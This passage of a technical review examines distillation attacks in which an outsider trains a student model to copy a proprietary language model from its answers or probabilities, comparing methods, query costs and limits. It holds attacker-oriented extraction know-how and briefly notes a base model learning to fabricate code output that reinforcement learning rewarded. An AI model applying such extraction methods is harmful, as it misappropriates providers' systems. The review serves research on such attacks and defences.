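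It isn't clear how much that missing detail matters. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured which tokens contribute most to the KL divergence between large and small models from the same family. Over the whole vocabulary, common tokens such as "the" and "a" contributed a disproportionate amount, even in places where neither model was likely to use them. The pattern disappeared when they counted only the most likely candidates. They regard these small differences as noise that interferes with the student's learning. If they are right, an attacker with only the top few probabilities may lose little of value. Hinton's digit example suggests that the missing detail does matter, but there each of the ten options was a meaningful alternative.

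Different tokenizers can be an obstacle even to an attacker who has all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher has one token for "barbershop" and the student needs two, the student has no single probability to compare with the teacher's. In *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, El Haddad and Colombo (2024) found that the vocabulary of the open model Bloomz contains only 30% of the tokens used by Mistral, another open model. Ordinary KL divergence doesn't work with such mismatched vocabularies, because it becomes infinite if the teacher gives any probability to a token the student lacks.

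Their universal logit distillation loss gets around this by ignoring which token each probability belongs to. It sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest, pads the shorter list with zeros, and adds up the absolute differences:

$$\sum_t \sum_i \left| q_{(i)}(t) - p_{(i)}(t) \right|$$

Here $p_{(i)}(t)$ is the teacher's $i$-th largest probability at position $t$. In the running example, the distance is $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4$. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the teacher's text plus 1.5 times this distance.

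The cross-entropy term is essential because a student that gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would have the teacher's preferences backwards, yet its distance would be zero. The student learns only how confident to be from the distance, so it has to learn which token to be confident about from the recorded text. The positions can also stop matching, because the tenth token under one tokenizer may belong to a different word from the tenth under the other. El Haddad and Colombo nevertheless report that the loss worked well for question answering and summarisation across several pairs of models.

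### Copying a very small model from its logits

In September 2025, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues reported a replication in *Clone What You Can't Steal* that used the highest logits returned by a model. They first estimated the teacher's output layer, which turns internal activations into logits, and kept that layer fixed in the student. They then trained the student's other layers on Wikipedia text, using the softened KL loss plus a cross-entropy term with a weight of 0.1. The whole process took less than 24 hours of GPU time.

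The six-layer student's internal activations had a cosine similarity of 97.6% to the teacher's. The student's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 7.31% higher than the teacher's. The gap was 7.7% on Wikipedia text that the student hadn't trained on.

These numbers probably overstate the quality of the copy. The teacher's perplexity was 1,826, so it predicted the text about as well as if it were guessing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. Models of this type usually have perplexities in the tens on such text, which suggests a problem with the test. The student's KL divergence from the teacher was 15.66. If that is an average per token, the student did worse than if it had given every token the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 with the teacher's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

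The activation similarity is also hard to interpret, because students with four to eight layers all scored between 97.3% and 97.7%, and the researchers didn't train a control student on a different teacher.

The teacher was distilGPT-2, which has six layers and about 81 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 8,000 times as many. The experiment also assumed that the service would return hundreds of exact, unrounded logits for each prediction, and it measured how well the student predicted Wikipedia text, not how well the student answered questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether an outsider could copy a large model's reasoning in this way.

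### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places. In distillation, the forward and reverse versions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

In the running example, the forward KL is 0.085 and the reverse KL is 0.092. The choice between them makes little difference when the student is already close to the teacher, but it matters when the student is too small to match the teacher and so has to make some kind of error.

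Forward KL weights each error by the teacher's probability, so it heavily punishes a student that almost never gives an answer the teacher often gives. Reverse KL weights errors by the student's probability, and punishes a student that often gives an answer the teacher almost never would. Suppose the teacher has two good answers to a question and gives them equally often. A small student might learn a muddled mixture of the two that often goes wrong, or it might learn just one of them well (the numbers are invented):

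| | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student that mixes the two | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Student that learns one | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL gives a lower loss for the student that gives bad answers 40% of the time than for the one that is nearly always right, and reverse KL does the opposite. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed reverse KL for small students for this reason. A large model can answer an open-ended question in many more ways than a small model can represent. Forward KL pushes a small student to cover them all, so the student gives probability to text the teacher would hardly ever write.

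The student that learned one answer well is the better product, but it is a misleading copy of the teacher because it hardly ever gives another answer that the teacher gives half the time.

Later work also often got good results with reverse KL but disputes that it is generally better. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the best choice depended on the task. They used forward KL for their main results on summarisation and arithmetic, and a mixture of forward and reverse KL that behaves much like forward KL for translation. Moving towards reverse KL made the students' summaries less varied but often better, though the gain in quality shrank when the students sampled at lower temperatures.

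*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on tokens other than the target. The reverse KL value alone therefore doesn't show how much of the teacher's distribution the student has learned.

Reverse KL is also hard to estimate from recorded answers, because it is an average over answers the student would give, and the attacker's file contains the teacher's answers. The attacker can correct for this by weighting each answer by $q_\theta(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$, but this ratio can become extremely large or small over hundreds of tokens. When Zhan and colleagues tried it with one pair of models, their estimates ranged from slightly below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, to about 100 billion. The practical alternative is to have the student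 write the answers.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own answers, so it can practise recovering from its mistakes, which it can't do under teacher forcing. Suppose the student starts its answer to the bakery question with "No, because", which the teacher would rarely write. The recorded answers don't show how to continue from there.

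Agarwal and colleagues call their method generalised knowledge distillation, or GKD. Each update goes as follows:

1. With probability $\lambda$, the student writes an answer to a prompt. Otherwise, the program takes an answer from a fixed dataset.
2. The teacher processes the answer and computes its own next-token distribution at every position.
3. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its distributions closer to the teacher's at those positions, using forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture.

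In the example, the teacher's distribution at the first position would show that "No" was a poor start, and its distributions after "No, because" would show how best to continue the answer from there.

The student has to write reasonably well before it can learn from its own answers, so training begins with ordinary fine-tuning. Agarwal and colleagues used T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. They compared on-policy training with standard distillation methods, such as training on the teacher's text with cross-entropy, by measuring how much each student improved from its starting point. On average, on-policy training produced 2.1 times the improvement of the standard methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

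GKD treats each answer as fixed once the student has written it. *MiniLLM* goes further and uses reinforcement learning to change which answers the student writes. Each token gets credit for how the rest of the answer turns out:

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \log \frac{p(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}{q_\theta(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}$$

Tokens earn credit when the teacher assigns the student's text a higher probability than the student does. On its own, this training was unstable. Some students learned to repeat phrases, because the teacher gave the repetition a high probability, and others learned to give empty answers, because longer ones tended to accumulate lower scores. To fix this, Gu and colleagues computed the next token's part of the loss exactly over the whole vocabulary, mixed the teacher's probabilities into the sampling with a weight of 0.2, and averaged the credit over the remaining tokens.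 Their students, with 120 million to 7 billion parameters, consistently did better than students trained with standard methods.

On-policy distillation has since become a common way to train language models, with much larger gains on reasoning tasks. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, from a specialised maths teacher of the same size. The student's average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 15.4% to 44.3%. They also trained students from several specialist teachers at once. Maths and programming combined well, but adding either to medicine lowered the medical scores.

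The teacher's probabilities can also steer a student towards wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 answers to each question, and checked whether the reverse KL loss was lower for its wrong answers than for its right ones. On SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge, the loss was lower for wrong answers on 59.7% of the questions with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one. On maths, the figure was 35–39%. The loss adds up over the whole answer, so differences in length may explain part of this. If the teacher really does give the wrong answers higher probability, training on its probabilities would make the student less accurate but a closer copy of the teacher.

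An outsider would struggle to use either GKD or *MiniLLM*, because the service would have to return probabilities for text the student wrote, not just for the teacher's own replies. The attacker would also have to keep querying the teacher throughout training. A run of 2,400 updates with 256 answers each would need the teacher to score about 614,000 answers, even if the attacker started with far fewer prompts.

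### Learning to tell the student from the teacher

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced the teacher's probabilities with a second model that they trained themselves. This model, the discriminator, reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score $D$. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score, and learns to rate the teacher's answers above the student's by minimising

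$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the discriminator can't tell the answers apart and scores them equally, the loss is 0.69.

In a warm-up pass through the data, the student trains on the teacher's text with cross-entropy and the discriminator learns to compare answers. The student then writes several answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the discriminator then trains on the student's latest answers. The researchers call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

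This turns out to be an indirect way of reducing reverse KL. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that an ideal discriminator's score would be

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q_\theta(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the three tokens in the running example were complete answers, their scores would be 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69, leaving out the constant. Their average, weighted by how often the student gives each answer, is −0.092, which is the reverse KL with a minus sign. Raising the average score therefore lowers the reverse KL, even though the attacker has never seen a probability from the teacher. A real discriminator only approximates this ideal, because it learns from a limited number of answers.

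Chi and colleagues collected one answer from GPT-5-Chat to each of 200,000 prompts, the same number of queries that cross-entropy training on those prompts would need. GPT-4o then compared the students' answers with its own. A score of 50 means that it rated the two equally, and GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. The last column shows an alternative to the discriminator, by Chen and colleagues:

| Student | Before distillation | Cross-entropy | Discriminator | Preference pairs |
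|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Students trained with the discriminator scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than those trained with cross-entropy. The largest gain is equivalent to taking two answers rated 8 out of 10 and raising one of them by about half a point. Human raters also preferred the discriminator-trained students more than half the time in almost every comparison. But the researchers picked the version of each student with the highest GPT-4o score, so the numbers are probably a little high.

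A 14-billion-parameter student that scores above GPT-5-Chat may not have learned everything GPT-5-Chat can do. The same student scored 50.0 before distillation, so this test does little to separate the models. The version trained with cross-entropy shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the version trained with a discriminator, but GPT-4o rated the cross-entropy version lower. Which student is the better copy depends on whether wording or overall quality matters more.

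Ma and colleagues tested the method again with three other judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gains over cross-entropy on four test sets were 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the judge. They also made training steadier by drawing half of the comparisons from the student's earlier answers, which raised scores by another 1 to 2 points. A discriminator that sees only the student's latest answers can stop detecting an old mistake, which the student may then start making again. They used 192,014 stored answers from GPT-5-Chat and sent it no queries during training.

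Freezing the discriminator gave much worse results in Chi and colleagues' experiment. After about 300 updates, the student had learned to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, much longer than the teacher's.

Chen and colleagues argue that the discriminator is unnecessary. They use direct preference optimisation, as in step two, with the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's as rejected, but they record the student's answers only once, before any training. The rejected answers provide examples of the student's own habits that it should drop, which cross-entropy alone does not. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 when the rejected answers were its own and 48.0 when they came from another model family.

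Their method matched or beat the discriminator in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, although they took the discriminator's scores from the original paper instead of running it themselves. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, training took about 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 40. Replacing the student's old answers with new ones partway through training worsened the results, probably because the new ones contrasted less with the teacher's. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues expect the method to be less reliable with students of 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers may already be about as good as the teacher's before training.

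### Reinforcement learning with a few dozen queries

Liang and colleagues tried to get more out of a much smaller number of queries. Their method, locality reinforced distillation (LoRD), sends each prompt to the teacher once and stores the answer. Training then goes in rounds:

1. The student writes two answers of its own to the prompt.
2. In the next round, the program checks how much more or less likely each answer has become under the updated student. The one that gained more counts as the better answer, $y^+$, and the other as the worse, $y^-$.
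3. The program trains the student to favour the better answer over the worse one, and the teacher's stored answer over the worse one.

The idea behind step 2 is that training on the teacher's answer also makes similar answers more likely, so the rise in probability can serve as a rough measure of similarity. If even the better answer looks too unlikely, the program uses the teacher's answer in its place, which helps training get started. Before some final rescaling, the loss is

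$$\log\frac{q_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{q_\theta(y^+ \mid x)} + \mathrm{clip}\left(\log\frac{q_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{q_\theta(y_{\text{teacher}} \mid x)}\right)$$

where "clip" limits the size of the second term. Without that term, the student would soon be learning mostly from its own judgements.

The teacher was GPT-3.5-turbo and the student was Llama3-8B. With 16 queries, LoRD raised the student's BLEU score for translating Finnish into English from 0.085 to 0.196. Cross-entropy raised it to 0.173, and the teacher scored 0.252. The gains for German and Czech were much smaller, at 0.006 and 0.004. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the student reached 78.5% accuracy after 64 queries with LoRD and 76.0% with cross-entropy, while the teacher scored 82.8%. The two methods showed no statistical difference on summarisation.

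Liang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that LoRD should need fewer queries. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, prompts of $N_Q$ tokens and answers of $N_R$ tokens, they estimate that cross-entropy needs on the order of $V^{N_Q} \cdot V^{N_R}$ queries to cover every possible prompt and answer. LoRD needs $V^{N_Q} \cdot C$, where $C$ is a constant, because the student explores alternative answers by itself. Both numbers are impossibly large for prompts of any length, and real students generalise from far fewer examples, so the formula doesn't predict how many queries an attacker would save. Liang and colleagues also argue that all the methods would reach the same result with enough data, so any advantage would be limited to small sets of recorded answers.

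The experiments also included a student trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's token probabilities. On PIQA it scored 75.9%, no better than a student trained with cross-entropy on text alone. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 46.3%, compared with 40.8% for LoRD and 38.1% for cross-entropy. But the cross-entropy score had a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, so this is weak evidence that the probabilities helped.

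## Why the student falls short even with good data

Even if the attacker's prompts cover the chosen domain and the teacher's answers are complete, with all their reasoning, both the student itself and the way it trains will make it differ from the teacher.

### Style before substance

In early 2023, many people believed that cheap open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from the web.

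About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the same training lowered the students' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
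| About 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad conversations didn't improve the students on tests of general knowledge or programming either.

The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's answer with one from ChatGPT, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt to estimate the closest match a student could reach. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the student with the most training data 81%, and ChatGPT on its second try 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after only 20 million tokens of training data. In one example, a student's explanation of how two reinforcement learning algorithms differ had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

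Repetition probably explains much of this. A habit such as opening with an overview occurs in thousands of records, so batch after batch pushes the weights in the same direction, while a particular fact may occur only once. Training on facts the base model doesn't know can also teach the student to guess. If the teacher names the singer of an obscure song, the student can lower its loss by becoming more likely to name a singer even when it doesn't know the right one. Gudibande and colleagues mention this risk as a reason not to imitate a model that knows more than the student.

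The drop on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, and a student trained on conversations tends to write longer answers. Some of the gain from the narrow dataset could also come from learning the short-answer format.

Data aimed at the task and a better base model both helped. Gudibande and colleagues thought that for LLaMA 13B to match ChatGPT broadly, it would need a dataset closer in size to the one used for pretraining.

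### What reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek's 2025 students improved on the kinds of test where the 2023 students had not, including mathematics and programming. Their dataset had almost 30 times as many tokens as the largest set in the 2023 experiments and contained long worked solutions. The base models were also newer. Since all three changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

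Style and substance are also harder to separate in mathematics, because trying an approach, checking it and going back is a style of writing that leads to more correct answers. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens that moved most in their students' rankings after training on long traces or on a large teacher's answers were mostly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student that picks up these habits can catch an arithmetic slip, but it can't work out by checking who sang a song it has never encountered. The 2023 warning therefore probably still applies to a domain like contract law, where many answers depend on a particular rule.

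### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A small student may be unable to represent everything a strong teacher does. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They summarised the results in a formula for the student's loss $L_S$ on ordinary web text:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

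Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss on the same kind of text, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach if it trained on that many tokens without a teacher. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their experiments.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks when the student has more parameters or trains on more tokens, and grows when the teacher gets better. The formula's middle factor lets the penalty follow one power law when the teacher is weak relative to the student and another when the teacher is strong.

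Improving the teacher thus lowers the first term and raises the second. With invented numbers:

| Teacher's loss | Penalty | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| 2.30 | 0.25 | 2.55 |
| 2.10 | 0.50 | 2.60 |

A given student learns best from a teacher of intermediate ability, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues observed it directly and found that the KL divergence between teacher and student always rose as the teacher improved. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training could be as hard for the student to match as a large one with less.

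The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%. When the penalty is positive, it always predicts that the student will do worse than its teacher, but some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

An attacker could respond by using a larger student, collecting more answers, or querying a weaker model from the same provider. But they can't use the formula to choose which model to query, because Busbridge and colleagues trained their students from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities. A student that starts from a capable base model and learns from text may reach the turning point somewhere else, or may not reach it with any commercially available teacher.

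Distillation doesn't always save computation. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training produces a better model with the same total computation. When the teacher already exists, as it does for an attacker, distillation can be more efficient, up to an amount of computation that rises with the student's size.

### Small students and long traces

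Li, Yue and colleagues found a similar effect in fine-tuning on text. They trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems, varying who wrote the solutions. The long traces came from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and the short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. In a separate comparison, the teachers were ordinary models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks:

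| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. Llama students showed the same shift. Smaller students also tended to do better with small teachers and larger students with large teachers, but this pattern was weaker, with differences of less than one point for the 1.5B and 3B students.

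Mixing the two kinds of trace helped. A 3B student trained on one long trace for every four short ones averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for a student trained on short traces alone. The researchers suggest that the mixture is closer to what a small model would write by itself.

Small models may still be able to learn from long traces, despite these results. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which did well on MATH-500, trained on over 100 times as many examples as Li, Yue and colleagues used, most of them with long reasoning. It also started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues found that such a version of the 1.5B model had much less trouble with long traces than the general one, and they suspect that small students struggle mainly because they know too little about the subject. If so, an attacker could make up for a student's small size with more data or a more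 specialised base model.

### Where the teacher's guidance is thin or wrong

More detailed information from the teacher doesn't remove these problems. Zhan and colleagues studied why training on KL divergence sometimes fails and found that the useful differences between teacher and student can be sparse. With a 4B Gemma student and a 12B teacher, the reverse KL averaged about 0.12 per token on maths and 0.78 on a set of open-ended instructions. In a maths solution, the two models agree at most positions and disagree mainly where the reasoning could take a different turn. A loss that treats every token alike therefore puts much of its weight on tokens where the models already agree. The same should be true of cross-entropy on recorded text.

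A teacher can also give the student's wrong answers a higher probability than its right ones, and using a bigger teacher hardly helps. Zhan and colleagues link such failures to students that confidently state falsehoods or lose the ability to correct themselves.

One remedy is to train the teacher further, with one reward for solving the task and another for staying close to the student's way of answering. In experiments, students of a teacher trained this way did better than students trained with standard methods. An attacker can't do this because it requires control of the teacher's weights.

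### A student that could not match its twin

A student can fail to copy its teacher perfectly even when both have the same architecture, so size isn't the whole problem. Stanton and colleagues tested this in 2021 with an image classifier called ResNet-20. The student could have matched the teacher exactly by learning the same weights. But after 300 passes through the data, it agreed with the teacher on only 78.95% of the training images, and after 5,000 passes it agreed on 83.3%.

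The student failed to match the teacher even on the images it had trained on, so a lack of suitable examples can't explain the failure. To find the cause, the researchers started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend or less, training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5% and above, the student and teacher agreed nearly 100% of the time. Gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts, and most starting points led to a different solution from the teacher's.

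More training data improved the student's agreement with the teacher on new images but made the training set harder to match. When both networks were larger and 50,000 synthetic images were added to the training set, agreement on that set fell to 95%, while agreement on new images stayed below 80%. Control students trained on a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as well, so this agreement was only partly evidence of copying. The method succeeded with a very small network for reading digits, where agreement passed 99%.

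*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students' agreement with their teachers always fell short of 100%, although students that agreed more gained more from distillation on small datasets. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, students that agreed more did worse. An attacker who only wants accuracy may therefore lose little from imperfect optimisation.

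It's uncertain how far the ResNet result carries over to a distillation attack. A language model student starts from pretrained weights, which are far more useful than random ones but still aren't the teacher's. The student might start unusually close to the teacher if both were built from the same public base model. Stanton and colleagues found that giving the student the teacher's initial random weights didn't help (agreement was 77.1% with them and 77.2% without), but a shared base model would probably be much closer to the finished teacher than those weights were.

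### One error per thousand tokens

Small differences at each token can add up over a long answer. Suppose the student makes a serious error once in every 1,000 tokens on average and never recovers from one. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $T$ the length of the answer, the chance of an answer without errors is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of containing an error that makes the answer wrong, the student gets a 1,000-token answer right with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For a 10,000-token answer, the probability is about one in 22,000. To get nine out of ten 10,000-token answers right, the student could make only one such error in about 95,000 tokens.

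The calculation assumes that errors are independent, are equally likely at every position, and always ruin the answer. None of these assumptions is quite true. Errors cluster at difficult steps, so an answer with one error is more likely to have others, and more answers are error-free than the formula predicts. Many differences from the teacher's text are also harmless changes of wording.

Teacher forcing makes matters worse, because the student trains only on contexts that the teacher wrote. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation on recorded answers as behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. After a mistake, the learner is in a situation the expert's records may not cover. If the student stays off course once it has gone wrong, then at the same error rate, doubling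 the answer from 100 to 200 tokens almost quadruples the average number of tokens it spends off course, from about 5 to 19.

Self-correction changes the picture. If the student finds and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before it finishes, the rate that matters is $\varepsilon(1-r)$:

| Errors repaired, at one error per 1,000 tokens | 1,000-token answer survives | 10,000-token answer survives |
|---|---|---|
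| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine errors out of ten lets the student write ten times as much at the same risk. (This ignores the extra tokens that the repairs take up.)

Real students must either recover from their errors or make serious ones far less often than once per 1,000 tokens. One student described in step two, trained on long traces, wrote about 16,000 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME. If a student solves 40% of problems at that length, the same formula gives about one unrepaired error per 17,000 tokens. *ReJump* (2025) offers some direct evidence. It compared distilled models with their base models and teachers on maths problems and a number puzzle. The solutions that the distilled models tried succeeded less often, but these models still got more final answers right because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones.

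An attacker can reduce compounding errors by collecting traces in which the teacher catches its own mistakes, but the student may make different ones. On-policy training addresses this directly by training the student on text it generates itself.

### New abilities or old ones

A student that solves more problems after distillation may have learned something new or become better at using what its base model already knew. Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem at $k=1$, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once at $k=256$.

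A model can become more accurate on a single attempt yet solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three problems. One model solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of the three 50% of the time. On a single attempt, the first model averages 60% accuracy and the second 50%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the first solves 85% of them on average, while the second solves practically all of them.

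Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on single attempts but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on one maths benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. However, DeepSeek's distilled 7B student stayed clearly above its base model at every number of attempts tested. The researchers concluded that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that the base model lacks.

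Kim and colleagues tested what a student gains from a teacher's reasoning patterns alone. They drew 256 answers from a 1.5B maths model to each of 7,500 questions and removed the questions it never got right. They then trained it on a stronger teacher's correct solutions to the rest, which were meant to teach it better habits but little new mathematics. The student's accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 60% to 68%, but when both models were given enough attempts at each question, the base model solved more. Of the 18 test questions that the base model had solved only one to four times in 256 tries, the student failed to solve 7 at all.

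DeepSeek's 1.5B student started from the same base model but did learn to solve problems that the base model could not. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and no more with 512. Kim and colleagues infer that distillation adds abilities only when the teacher's answers contain new knowledge.

That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and about 800,000 examples, while theirs had at most 30,000, all on questions within the base model's reach. The gap on the AIME is also only 4 problems out of 30. Another of their experiments shows how much distillation can do without outside knowledge. When they trained a 1.5B model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. When they trained it on answers from a version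 of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning, it rose by 11.6 points, from 62.6% to 74.2%.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

An attacker who can check answers automatically could skip the teacher and use reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek's 32B student did much better than the same base model trained that way, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that even a small number of distillation examples can be enough to outperform reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the teacher's more flexible reasoning, such as trying a problem from several angles.

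Javaheri and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained students on the same questions with each method. For all the students in the table except the smallest, the teacher was a 14B Qwen model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
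|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The results probably conflict with DeepSeek's because the teachers and the data differed. Javaheri and colleagues used a much weaker teacher than DeepSeek's and collected one answer per question. When they gave some of the teachers up to 64 attempts and kept only correct answers, the students gained about one point at best.

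The table also shows how much the base model matters. The Qwen and Llama students with 3 billion parameters learned from the same teacher, but one ended at 71.6 and the other at 19.8. The Llama student gained more, yet it remained far below where the Qwen model had started. (It also trained on an easier set of questions.)

Distillation beat reinforcement learning in one case, with a Qwen2.5 maths model of 7 billion parameters. The base model tended to write Python code and make up the output instead of running the code. Because the made-up output was often right, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The teacher never answered this way, so distillation removed the habit, and the student scored 84.7 against 79.3 for reinforcement learning. Distillation can evidently replace a base model's habits as well as draw on them.

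*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 ICML paper, offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. It found that reinforcement learning improves single-attempt performance more, while distillation more efficiently extends the "reasoning boundary", the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts. The paper attributes the difference to the training losses. Distillation's cross-entropy loss, like forward KL, makes the student spread its probability over more solutions, including some bad ones, while reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions that already work.

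Distillation can enable a student to solve a hard problem occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then make it do so often. In the table, the combination scored highest for every base model, with the largest gains for Llama and Gemma. A student that looks weak straight after distillation may therefore still be useful to an attacker. The ICML paper argues that anyone testing a defence should measure the student's boundary as well as its single-attempt score.

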